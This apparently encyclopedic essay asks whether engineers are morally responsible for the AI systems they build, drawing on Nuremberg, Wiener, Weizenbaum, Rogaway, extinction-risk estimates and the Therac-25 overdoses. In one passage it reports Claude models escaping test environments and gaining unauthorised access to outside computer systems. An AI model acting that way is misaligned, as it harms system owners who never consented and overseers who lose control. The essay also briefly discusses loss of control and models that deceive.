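# Are engineers morally responsible for the AI systems they build?

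## What it means to hold an engineer responsible

Engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) make choices that affect other people, often many of them and often far away. How far the engineers must answer for the results is a question in moral philosophy, and a practical one for anyone deciding whether to take a job, finish a task or refuse it. Physicists argued over their own responsibility after the atomic bomb, and computer scientists did the same when armies began to rely on their programs. People disagree partly over facts about how companies build AI systems, and partly because they use the word "responsible" to mean several different things.

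Suppose a company assigns an engineer to help train a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. One customer, a government agency, plans to use the model to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent. The engineer has a small part in the project. She writes the code that scores the model's answers during training, so that better answers become more likely, and her manager wants it by Friday. In a test, she notices that the model flags honest claims more often when the claimant writes in clumsy English. She does not know whether this pattern will survive the remaining months of training, or whether agency staff will check the flags before they stop anyone's payments. She will never meet the claimants. She also has a much vaguer worry that a later version of the model might help somebody make a weapon.

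### Senses of responsibility

Suppose she delivers the code, the agency uses the model, and two years later a man wrongly loses his payments and then his flat. Is she responsible? The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*, to show that this is more than one question. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew; he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" describes his job, and the second describes what he caused. Hart separated four senses of the word: role, cause, liability and capacity (roughly, whether a person is able to understand and control what he does).

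Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. If the man would have kept his payments under different scoring code, the engineer's work was one cause of his losing them. Causing harm isn't enough to make her blameworthy, since a storm can cause a shipwreck without being to blame for it. Her causal role may also be hard to establish, because other people chose the training data, the agency set the threshold for treating a claim as suspicious, and a clerk failed to check.

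Legal liability concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay. The man would probably sue the agency or the company, because employers are commonly legally responsible for what their staff do at work. So the engineer could be morally at fault and still face no legal consequences. Conversely, the law can make a company pay for an injury that nobody there could reasonably have prevented.

Then there are the duties of a role. Hers may oblige her to report the test result whether or not it troubles her. The legal theorist Peter Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues that public offices carry responsibilities because of the authority and power that go with them, rather than because of the mental and physical capacities of whoever holds them. He is writing about public institutions, but if the idea carries over to a company, it puts more weight on the executive who can cancel the contract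 than on the engineer who can only object to it. (A role can also require something wrong, so "it was my job" cannot be the end of the matter.)

When people argue about responsibility for AI, they usually mean moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make blame or praise appropriate. On most accounts, the person must also have had some control over the outcome, some knowledge of what might happen and some freedom to act otherwise.

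So far we have looked back from the eviction. On the Friday when the code is due, nobody has lost anything yet, and the engineer has to decide what she ought to do. Philosophers therefore distinguish backward-looking responsibility, which is being open to blame or praise for what has happened, from forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to see that something does or does not happen. The two often go together, because neglecting a forward-looking responsibility is a common reason for later blame. But a new employee who inherits the faulty model may have a duty to fix the fault even though she did nothing to create it.

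Forward-looking responsibility can require more than following a procedure. *The Food Warden*, a paper on safety in synthetic biology, borrows the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between a duty in the narrow sense, which prescribes an action, and a responsibility, which prescribes an outcome. If company rules require the engineer to run a fairness test, she complies by running it. If she is responsible for seeing that honest claimants keep their payments, she must also act if the system fails the test. It is harder to say how much one junior employee can owe in this stronger sense, because the outcome depends on many people she does not control.

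Her distance from the claimants also makes her responsibility harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the designers of an automated decision system rarely see how its decisions affect people, and the effects may arrive years after the programming. Such distance can weaken a person's sense of responsibility, though the man without a flat could fairly reply that how responsible she feels makes no difference to him. But distance also limits what she can know about the consequences, and how much she is to blame depends partly on what she could have known.

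### Engineers, companies and the range of harm

"Engineer" here, like "computing professional", means anyone whose work is to design, build, test, deploy or manage computer systems. This includes the researcher who proposes a training method and the manager who approves a release, as well as the person who writes the code. The definition doesn't depend on having a licence. In some branches of engineering, the law reserves certain work for people with a licence, but most software work requires none, so a licence is a poor guide to who can do harm with a computer. Users, investors and governments may also bear responsibility, on other grounds.

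Some of these engineers work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work for firms that build products on top of those models, or for agencies like the one in the example. A frontier company's decisions have unusually wide effects because many customers use the same model, and a fault in it can appear in all their products at once.

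"AI risk" means the harm that AI systems may do, which ranges widely. At one end is harm to particular people. For example, judges in several American states have used computer-generated risk scores when deciding on sentences and parole. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and found that they predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether that analysis was correct, but highlights another of the investigation's findings, that the judges did not fully understand how the program calculated the scores.

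The harms at the other end are catastrophes that have not happened, such as a model helping someone make a weapon capable of killing millions, or systems becoming so capable that people lose control of them, with human extinction as the worst case. An investigator can compare a risk score with what a defendant went on to do, but evidence about a future catastrophe has to come from forecasts, reasoning about how such systems might behave, and tests of existing ones. The engineer might be able to trace her part in what happened to the man who lost his flat. But in the case of a catastrophe, she would be adding a tiny amount to a danger that everybody shares, and it is much less clear how to count that against her.

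### How scientists came to answer for the uses of their work

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway credits the experience of the atomic scientists, the Nuremberg trials and the environmental movement with spreading the idea that scientists and engineers should consider social effects when choosing their work. The Nuremberg trials rejected the excuse an employee is most likely to give, that they were following orders.

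The Allies tried leading figures of Nazi Germany at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946, and the defence argued that most of the defendants had acted under Hitler's orders. The tribunal rejected this argument because "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and the law could be enforced only by punishing individuals. The United Nations then asked its International Law Commission to set down the principles behind the judgment. The fourth principle in the commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* (1950) is that a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The seventh is that complicity, meaning participation in a wrong that others carry out, is also a crime.

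Pressure from a superior does not always remove a moral choice. In a later Nuremberg judgment, which the Mazal Library reproduces, the judges said that a subordinate who kills someone he knows to be innocent cannot plead that disobedience would have meant a few days of confinement. An engineer at a technology company can usually resign. She would lose her salary and, in some cases, her visa or health insurance, but she would still have a choice, so "my manager told me to" looks like a weak excuse.

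The comparison should not go much further. Prosecutors at Nuremberg charged the defendants with aggressive war, murder and enslavement, whereas training a language model is ordinarily lawful, and whether it wrongs anybody is in dispute. The Commission also took the crime of "waging" aggressive war to cover only high-ranking officers and high state officials; some of its members had feared that it might cover everyone in uniform. Nuremberg therefore offers the engineer the fairly narrow lesson that an instruction to do something wrong does not by itself excuse her for doing it.

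Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had to decide whether sharing his work would be wrong in the first place. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. Afterwards, a researcher at an aircraft corporation asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that scholars by custom gave information to anyone who seriously sought it, but that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could assume that doing so was innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He believed guided missiles had no practical use except to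 kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not want to take part in that.

Wiener acknowledged that his refusal would not stop the project. The paper belonged to the government and the company could obtain it with enough effort, so he could "only protest *pro forma*". He valued the chance to raise the issue in public, and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves how to answer similar requests. He added that he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". That promise had more force than the refusal, because the government had no copies of papers he had not yet written. But his case for refusing depends heavily on his claim about what missiles were for. A colleague who believed that missiles would deter an attack could have agreed with everything Wiener wrote about the responsibility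 of scientists and still sent the paper.

Eight years later, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, warned the public that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race (Russell and Einstein, 1955). Einstein signed the warning shortly before his death. Russell had described the effects of nuclear war in a BBC broadcast in December 1954, and according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement of scientific opinion should come next. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* acknowledged that experts considered the worst outcome possible, not certain, but added that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest.

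The manifesto's signatories expected any ban on hydrogen bombs to collapse once war began, because a side that built them would defeat a side that did not. They therefore urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists to meet and assess the danger, but they did not ask physicists to stop work. A conference followed in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and it led to an international organisation of the same name, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. The signatories took on a forward-looking responsibility that came more from what they knew than from what they had made, so it suited Hermann Muller, a geneticist, as well as Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb.

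Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, applied this kind of thinking to software. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes huge military and government systems that teams of programmers had patched together over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left and nobody understood the whole of it, yet officials deferred to its output as if no human being had been involved. Weizenbaum still held the programmers responsible, writing that the computer scientist, "like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences". He called "if I don't do it, someone else will" a "thoroughly immoral position". Because the public learned about computers largely from the people who built them, he argued, those people also had a duty not to exaggerate what the machines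 could do.

In one of his examples, he asked whether governments and large corporations would use speech recognition mainly to spy on private conversations. They can use it for that, but people also use it to dictate on ordinary phones and to produce captions for deaf viewers. An engineer who had turned down such work in 1972 because of its likely uses would have foreseen only some of them.

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) developed the argument at length. According to *The Limits of Computation*, the book's central claim is that there should be limits to what people give computers to do. Yet in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Computer Power and Human Reason Quotes*, Weizenbaum wrote that his judgements had no moral force except on himself, and that he urged others only to consider the consequences of what they did. This asks much less than the essay did, because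 a person can consider the consequences carefully, conclude that someone else would do the work anyway, and carry on.

The engineer with the troubling test result still has to decide by Friday. Some people would tell her that her decision is above all a moral one. This view, the moral framing, treats AI development first as a question of what builders may do to others. Its critics see a technical, commercial or security problem that moral language does little to solve. Are the stakes moral, and are they moral in the same way for a wrongly stopped payment and for a catastrophe? If harm comes, who is responsible, when hundreds of people worked on the model and a colleague would have written the scoring code had she refused? If she turns to her profession's code of ethics, what does it require of her, and do such codes change what anyone does? If she decides to object, what did the employees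 and students who protested, refused or resigned before her achieve?

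## The argument that the main stakes in building AI are moral

People who put the moral question first rarely set out their reasoning step by step, but most of them rely on something like this argument:

1. Technical work shifts power and risk from some people to others.
2. Technologies are not neutral, because their design makes some uses and some social arrangements easier than others.
3. Most of the people who bear the risks of AI have not consented to them.
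4. The people who build AI have choices about what to build and how.
5. So building AI is a moral act before it is a technical one.

Even if the premises in the first four lines are all true, they establish only that building AI raises moral questions, as building a bridge does. The conclusion also requires that these questions take priority over the technical ones.

### Power and design

Rogaway wrote his essay on cryptography after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 how widely governments were monitoring private communications. He thought cryptography was plainly political, because it affects who can read whose messages, and therefore who has power over whom. He complained that most academic cryptographers saw their field as a politically neutral set of puzzles.

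Rogaway separates implicit politics from overt politics. Scientists engage in implicit politics when their technical work changes power relations as a by-product, and in overt politics when they campaign or use other ordinary democratic methods. Rotblat, the bomb physicist who helped to launch the Russell-Einstein manifesto, did both. Rogaway argues that Rotblat's life's work would have been political even if he had avoided every campaign. So a scientist can stay out of overt politics, but she can't avoid implicit politics by ignoring it.

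Rogaway's best example is identity-based encryption, a piece of mathematics that looks harmless. In ordinary public-key encryption, Bob creates his own secret key and nobody else needs to have it. Identity-based encryption is more convenient, because Alice can send Bob a secret message knowing only his email address. But a central authority has to issue everyone's secret keys, so it can read all their messages, and a government that wants to read them can go to that authority. The system creates this risk even if nobody intended it. Rogaway acknowledges that researchers can reduce the danger by splitting the authority's master key among several parties, but he thinks that technologies usually keep their original tendencies as they develop.

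The political theorist Langdon Winner had made the general case 35 years earlier. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he discussed the idea that we can judge machines by the forms of power and authority they embody, as well as by their efficiency and side effects. He argued that the design or arrangement of a device sometimes settles an issue in a community, and that some technologies require a particular kind of political relationship, or are at least strongly compatible with one.

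The fraud model from the earlier example fits the first description. Legislators could publicly debate how many honest claimants an agency should put under suspicion to catch one cheat. If a contractor simply picks the score above which a claim counts as suspicious, he makes that decision for them, perhaps without realizing it.

It is less clear that frontier AI fits the second. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people in more and more fields, tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. But developers have some control over this. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release the weights of its Kimi K3 model, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Releasing the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, lets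 anyone with enough hardware run it. This spreads power more widely but also makes misuse harder to stop.

The second premise holds in a modest form. Design makes some outcomes easier and others harder, and the people who choose the design share responsibility for that. But design does not decide everything, since the same encryption can protect a dissident's letters or stop a customer from copying a film she has paid for.

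Much of Rogaway's case applies to AI, but cryptographers have two advantages. They can tell from the definition of identity-based encryption that the authority will hold all the keys. The engineer with the fraud model never wrote a rule against clumsy English, and she discovered the pattern only by testing. Cryptographers can also offer a remedy, since ordinary encryption is cheap, easy to share and tends to protect people with little power. AI researchers have no remedy that simple for a benefit claimant.

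Rogaway was not writing about extinction either. He mentioned superintelligent robots only to say that he did not lose sleep over them, whereas mass surveillance seemed to him to be already happening. His essay therefore supports a moral view of present harms better than it supports a moral view of feared catastrophes.

### Risks that people did not agree to

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, separate the people who decide about a risk from those who face it and those who benefit from it. On the roads, these are largely the same people. With the fraud model, the agency decides and saves the money, while the claimants face the risk and depend on a decision they have no say in. Douglas and colleagues warn that such dependence can become domination, which in political theory means being subject to someone else's unchecked power.

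They also point out that a person can do wrong without doing harm, for example by driving recklessly and hitting nobody. If that is right, a company can't justify gambling with other people's safety just by showing that nobody was hurt.

Some technical researchers already accept a principle of this kind. Rogaway quotes the developers of Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, objecting to experiments that "indiscriminately endanger strangers without their knowledge or consent". They were responding to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who had attacked the network and allegedly supplied data to the FBI. AI companies have since endangered strangers by accident. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* recounts three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised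 access to real computer systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. Anthropic had deliberately run the tests without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and misconfigured environments contributed to the incidents.

Still, a rule against imposing any risk without individual consent would forbid driving to work. We accept the risks of traffic partly because most of us travel and because elected governments set the speed limits. So the third premise is more plausible if it means that people have had no fair share in the decision. Voters have some influence over AI through their governments, although it is hard to point to any public decision about how large a chance of human extinction is acceptable.

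### What a 10% chance of extinction implies

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that the number was his own estimate, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from existing models low.

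To compare such a risk with others, we can multiply the probability by the number of people who would die. The result is the expected number of deaths. With a world population of roughly 8 billion, it looks like this:

| Chance of extinction within a decade | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 |

The expected figure of 800 million deaths is an average over the two possible outcomes in this scenario, that everyone dies or that no one does. It leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, and philosophers disagree about how much those people should count.

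The odds matter a great deal because delay harms people too. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites the resistance to self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers. If this is right, people die in crashes that switching to them earlier would have prevented, and those people did not consent to the delay.

Suppose that pausing AI development for a year would halve the chance of extinction but delay medicines that would have saved a million lives. (Both numbers are invented.) If the chance of extinction is 10%, Hubinger's figure, the pause saves 400 million expected lives, and at 1% it saves 40 million, both far more than the million lost. At 0.01% it saves only 400,000, so by this arithmetic the pause would be a mistake, as it would be at any chance below one in 4,000.

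But this conclusion depends largely on the assumption that a pause would halve the danger. If a pause removed only a hundredth of the danger, it would save 8 million expected lives at odds of 10% and 800,000 at odds of 1%, so it would be worth a million lives in the first case but not in the second. People who agree about the size of the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much it would reduce that danger.

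Hubinger's 10% estimate can't be checked against past cases, because AI has never caused an extinction. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but the typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. That is odd, because a disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from any cause. The wording of the question, or the mix of people answering it, evidently made a large difference. The survey also covered outcomes short of extinction, so it doesn't confirm Hubinger's estimate.

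Uncertainty about the odds is not a good reason to treat them as zero, however. If someone is 90% confident that the true figure is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that Hubinger's figure is right, her overall estimate should be about 1%, which means some 80 million expected deaths. But the same method would let almost any frightening story dominate our decisions if we gave it a little credence. She needs some reason to take the 10% seriously, such as evidence from tests of real models, and people who have seen the same evidence still disagree about it.

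Consent matters even when the risk is very low. A patient might accept a one in 10,000 chance of dying in exchange for a better knee, but a surgeon who operated without asking her would wrong her, even if the operation went perfectly. Likewise, if the chance of extinction from AI were 0.01%, the expected benefits might outweigh the risk, but people could still object that a few companies had made the decision for them. AI developers would die too, which is some evidence that they are sincere, but that doesn't give them permission to take the risk on other people's behalf.

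### Choices and the ethic of responsibility

The fourth premise is that builders have choices. Rogaway proposes an "ethic of responsibility" for making them, based on three truths: the work of scientists and engineers transforms society, it can do so for better or for worse, and it is obscure enough that they have something essential to add to public debate. Under this ethic, they should at least refuse work that damages humanity or the environment. They should also try to promote the social good, though Rogaway admits that it can be impossible to foresee how people will use a piece of research.

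The third truth applies most directly to our engineer. She may be one of very few people who know that the model treats clumsy writers unfairly, and neither the claimants nor their elected representatives can object to what they don't know about.

Professional organisations endorsed this ethic after the Second World War, but Rogaway thinks few engineers took it seriously. American companies easily recruited hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers to build weapons. In nearly 20 years of advising computer science students, he found that the social value of a job almost never affected their decisions. He searched the web for advice on choosing between job offers, and none of the top five results suggested considering what the employer does. One candidate for a job in his department told him "I am a body without a soul," apparently in earnest.

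This evidence is weak. It comes largely from one university and one web search. An engineer who joined a weapons company may also have thought hard about the ethics and concluded that the weapons would prevent a war. Rogaway shows that many engineers did not share his conclusions, but not that they lacked a sense of responsibility.

He mentions the rise of individualism as a cause of the decline, but mainly blames technological optimism, the belief that technology makes life better and that further innovation will take care of any side effects. For an optimist, good technical work is itself a contribution to society, so an engineer has little left to decide. Extreme pessimism has the same effect, because if every choice leads to a bad outcome, it hardly matters which one an engineer makes. Responsibility makes sense only on a view between the two, where technology can turn out well or badly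 and people's choices help determine which.

A version of this optimism is now common at frontier AI companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe, and their executives have suggested that safety and capability don't inherently conflict. If so, an engineer who makes models more capable is also making them safer. They may be right, and their more powerful models do seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, says that researchers so far have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

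Marks also says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Such pressure limits a chief executive's choices, and a junior engineer's even more, but it rarely removes them all. Our engineer can't cancel the contract, but she can tell her manager about the test result before Friday.

Building AI is a moral act before it is a technical one in the sense that people should ask whether to build something before they ask how to build it well. A technically excellent fraud model might still be one that nobody should use. But the engineer can't answer the moral question first and the technical one afterwards, because whether it is acceptable to deploy the model depends on whether the unfair pattern survives training and whether staff check the flags. She has to keep returning to both questions as she works.

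### Other ways of seeing the problem

Many people think the main question about AI is not a moral one. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes factions in the debate, some concerned with business revenue and others with national security, that often promote their own view as though there were no alternative. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and each of the rival views has some merit.

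Many researchers treat AI risk as a technical problem, which leaves largely open what to do until it is solved. They think models misbehave because nobody yet knows how to train them reliably, and that the remedy is better research. Anthropic, for example, has built automated tools that search its models for deception and other failures. An engineer with excellent values and a bad training method will still produce a dangerous model, and she can't learn how to fix it from moral argument. But if Hubinger is right that there is no plan for superintelligence, somebody has to decide, with help from alignment research but not on that basis alone, whether companies may keep building while they look for one.

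Others see a race between states. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, alarm grew in Washington that the United States might lose its lead in AI to China, or that the world would come to depend on Chinese technology. This concern is partly moral, since a government has a duty to protect its citizens from a hostile power. People who hold this view are also right that if an engineer and her colleagues stop work for reasons of conscience, they have no way to make a foreign laboratory stop too.

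The argument depends on how the rival would behave, and the evidence on that is mixed. Transformer notes that Moonshot itself did not place K3 at the frontier, and that China was reportedly considering restrictions on models with advanced capabilities. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026, though such talks are far from an agreement. Still, the moral view adds a useful question about people in neither country, who would face the consequences of a reckless race without having chosen either side.

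Kapoor and colleagues think that the central problem is institutional. They expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. The idea comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both assume that a superintelligent system would overcome every obstacle. People who believe this naturally concentrate on the models. Kapoor and colleagues would rather have many defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

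Their approach suits the fraud model well. A right of appeal, and a rule that a person must check each flag before payments stop, would protect the claimant even if the engineer had been careless. The approach also gives proper weight to benefits. If AI can discover drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they want to ask how to make testing faster while keeping it safe. An engineer who thinks only about what she might do wrong is unlikely to ask that.

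Resilience is less reassuring against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that a slower and better defended society would have more chances to stop a disaster before it caused extinction. Good institutions still depend on people inside them telling the truth. An appeals process, for example, works much better if the company has disclosed what its engineer found.

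### Objections to putting morality first

The literary theorist Stanley Fish thinks academics should leave saving the world to others. In a passage Rogaway quotes, he advises, "Do your job; don't try to do someone else's job". Rogaway replies that this advice may be harmless for literary theorists, whom nobody expects to change the world, but that scientists and engineers do change it, and society pays for much of their work.

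Fish was writing about professors, but there is a better case for his advice in a company than Rogaway allows in his reply. Suppose the engineer decides that the agency is too harsh on claimants in general and quietly adjusts the scoring code to let more doubtful claims through. She has then imposed her own values on the public without anyone's consent, which is the problem described in the third premise. Respecting other people's authority to decide is a moral reason to stay within her role. But it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the test result, because reporting it is part of her job, and her manager and the agency can't exercise their authority properly without knowing what she knows.

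Another worry is that moral talk about distant catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The linguist Emily Bender lends this some support in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term "AI" has been a marketing device from the start, that it lumps together unrelated technologies, and that scientists who use it draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites researchers who dispute the motives and values behind claims about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area. If "AI risk" covers both a fraud model and a hypothetical superintelligence, a company can talk about the superintelligence while it neglects the fraud model.

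That would be a good reason to say which risk we mean, but not much of a reason to ignore the larger one, because the odds of a catastrophe don't depend on whether somebody finds it convenient to talk about. The objection does have practical force, however, because time and money are limited. On Friday our engineer can do something definite for the claimants, whereas her worry about a future weapon is too vague to act on, so the present harm should probably come first for her that week. A colleague who tests models for dangerous knowledge of weapons would have different priorities.

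Finally, moral criticism can end up blaming individuals for what governments ought to settle. Conscientious engineers are a poor substitute for law, which also binds careless ones. But critics need not aim at individuals. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed a statement in November 2026 about the severe risks of Anthropic's work, and that the statement addressed the company's conduct. (The Center for AI Safety led the statement and also publishes the newsletter.) Rogaway, too, was more concerned with how his profession acted as a whole. When a field neglects the social value of its work, he wrote, the failure "falls on no one in particular, and yet it falls on everyone". That may be true of a profession, but it leaves open how much of the failure each engineer is responsible for.

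## When a builder is responsible for what a system does

In the case of the man who lost his benefit payments and his flat, we would usually blame an individual engineer only if she helped to cause the harm, could have known that it might happen, and was free to act otherwise. Computing makes each of these conditions harder to apply.

### Cause, knowledge and freedom

Harm from a computer system usually has many causes. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators highlighted factors including design errors, human errors, organisational culture and a lack of training, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a harm would not have happened without each of several failings, everyone who contributed to one of them helped to cause it, so a great many people meet the causal condition. In the benefits case, the clerk may meet it as well as the engineer.

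The condition can also seem to excuse everyone. Suppose the training data and the scoring code were each enough to bias the model against clumsy English. The engineer could truthfully say that better code alone would not have removed the bias, and whoever chose the data could say the same about better data. Yet the man lost his payments because of what they both did. A sensible test of causation has to count both of them, so it can't depend only on whether the harm would have happened without the engineer.

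Knowledge is harder still, because we blame people for some things they didn't know. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn tells of a programmer who had to write code that moved an X-ray device up and down a pole. He solved that puzzle and never considered that somebody might be underneath. A technician later set the device to tabletop height while a patient was still lying on the table, and it crushed him. The programmer could have foreseen this by asking how hospitals used the device.

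What a person ought to foresee also changes with experience. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a worm, a program that copies itself, on the early internet as an experiment, and it spread much faster than he had expected. Few people then knew how worms behaved, so it is debatable whether he was negligent, but nobody would accept ignorance as an excuse now. Our engineer is in a worse position than either man because she has seen the test result. She can say she didn't know whether the pattern would last, but she can't say the possibility never occurred to her.

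A deadline and a demanding manager still leave her free to speak. Computing affects freedom more by moving it from one person to another. Officials who decided on benefits, student loans or speeding fines once had some discretion to consider each person's circumstances. In several countries, computers now make many of these decisions, and the discretion has passed to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into programs. The clerk who sees a flag on the man's claim may have little power to override it. If that reduces the clerk's responsibility, it should increase the system designers' responsibility.

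### Six overdoses and many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made it. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

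The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays required a beam about 100 times as strong, which had to hit a target and then pass through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. The great danger was that the strong beam would come on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

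An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer wrote that software over several years, adapting it from an older machine and leaving very little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. In it, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the number.

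Operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, so AECL let them copy some of the data by pressing the return key. When something went wrong, the screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. Malfunctions were so frequent, and usually so harmless, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. One operator testified that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

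On 21 March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error meant the software could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at its X-ray setting.

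The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose much too low, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the beam came on again. The intercom was broken and somebody had unplugged the video monitor, so she learned that the patient was in trouble only when he pounded on the door. His prescription was for 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the overdose.

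AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault. One reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital started using the machine again, and on 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce the malfunction whenever they wanted, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed.

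The programmer certainly helped to cause the deaths, but that isn't enough to blame him for them. The Therac-20 contained the same error, which only blew fuses because the independent circuits kept the beam off. The error became deadly when AECL removed that protection. We also can't say what the programmer ought to have known, because he left the company in 1986 and the AECL employees whom lawyers questioned could tell them nothing about his education or experience.

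The operator was the person most directly involved in the harm, but she had the least reason to expect it. She believed the machine could not overdose anyone, and the screen showed a low dose.

We can judge AECL more easily if we follow what its staff learned and when. In June 1985 a physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked whether the electron beam could come on without the magnets spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, the company suspected a faulty switch, though it couldn't make the switch fail. It changed the design and told hospitals the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Canadian regulators wanted certain malfunctions to end the treatment, so that an operator could no longer press a key to continue. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press the key from five to three.

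A hospital in Yakima, Washington, then reported a strange burn. In February 1986 an AECL supervisor replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By the time of the first accident in Tyler, some people at AECL knew about several suspicious injuries and could have warned every hospital. Blame for the original design is hard to assign because many people contributed to it, but it is much easier to assign for the failure to pass on those reports.

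Other people had missed chances to prevent the deaths too. American regulators had required AECL to show only that the machine was substantially equivalent to an existing product before selling it. The law did not require hospitals to report injuries. The last overdose, in January 1987, came from a different software error, which supports Leveson and Turner's warning that fixing each flaw as it appears does not make a system safe. They object to attributing an accident to a single cause, but they were trying to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. An investigator can want to change many things about a system without blaming someone for each of them.

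### Barriers to accountability

In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 case to argue that society was holding people accountable less and less for harm done by computers. She identified four barriers to accountability: the involvement of many people ("many hands"), the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and ownership of software without liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

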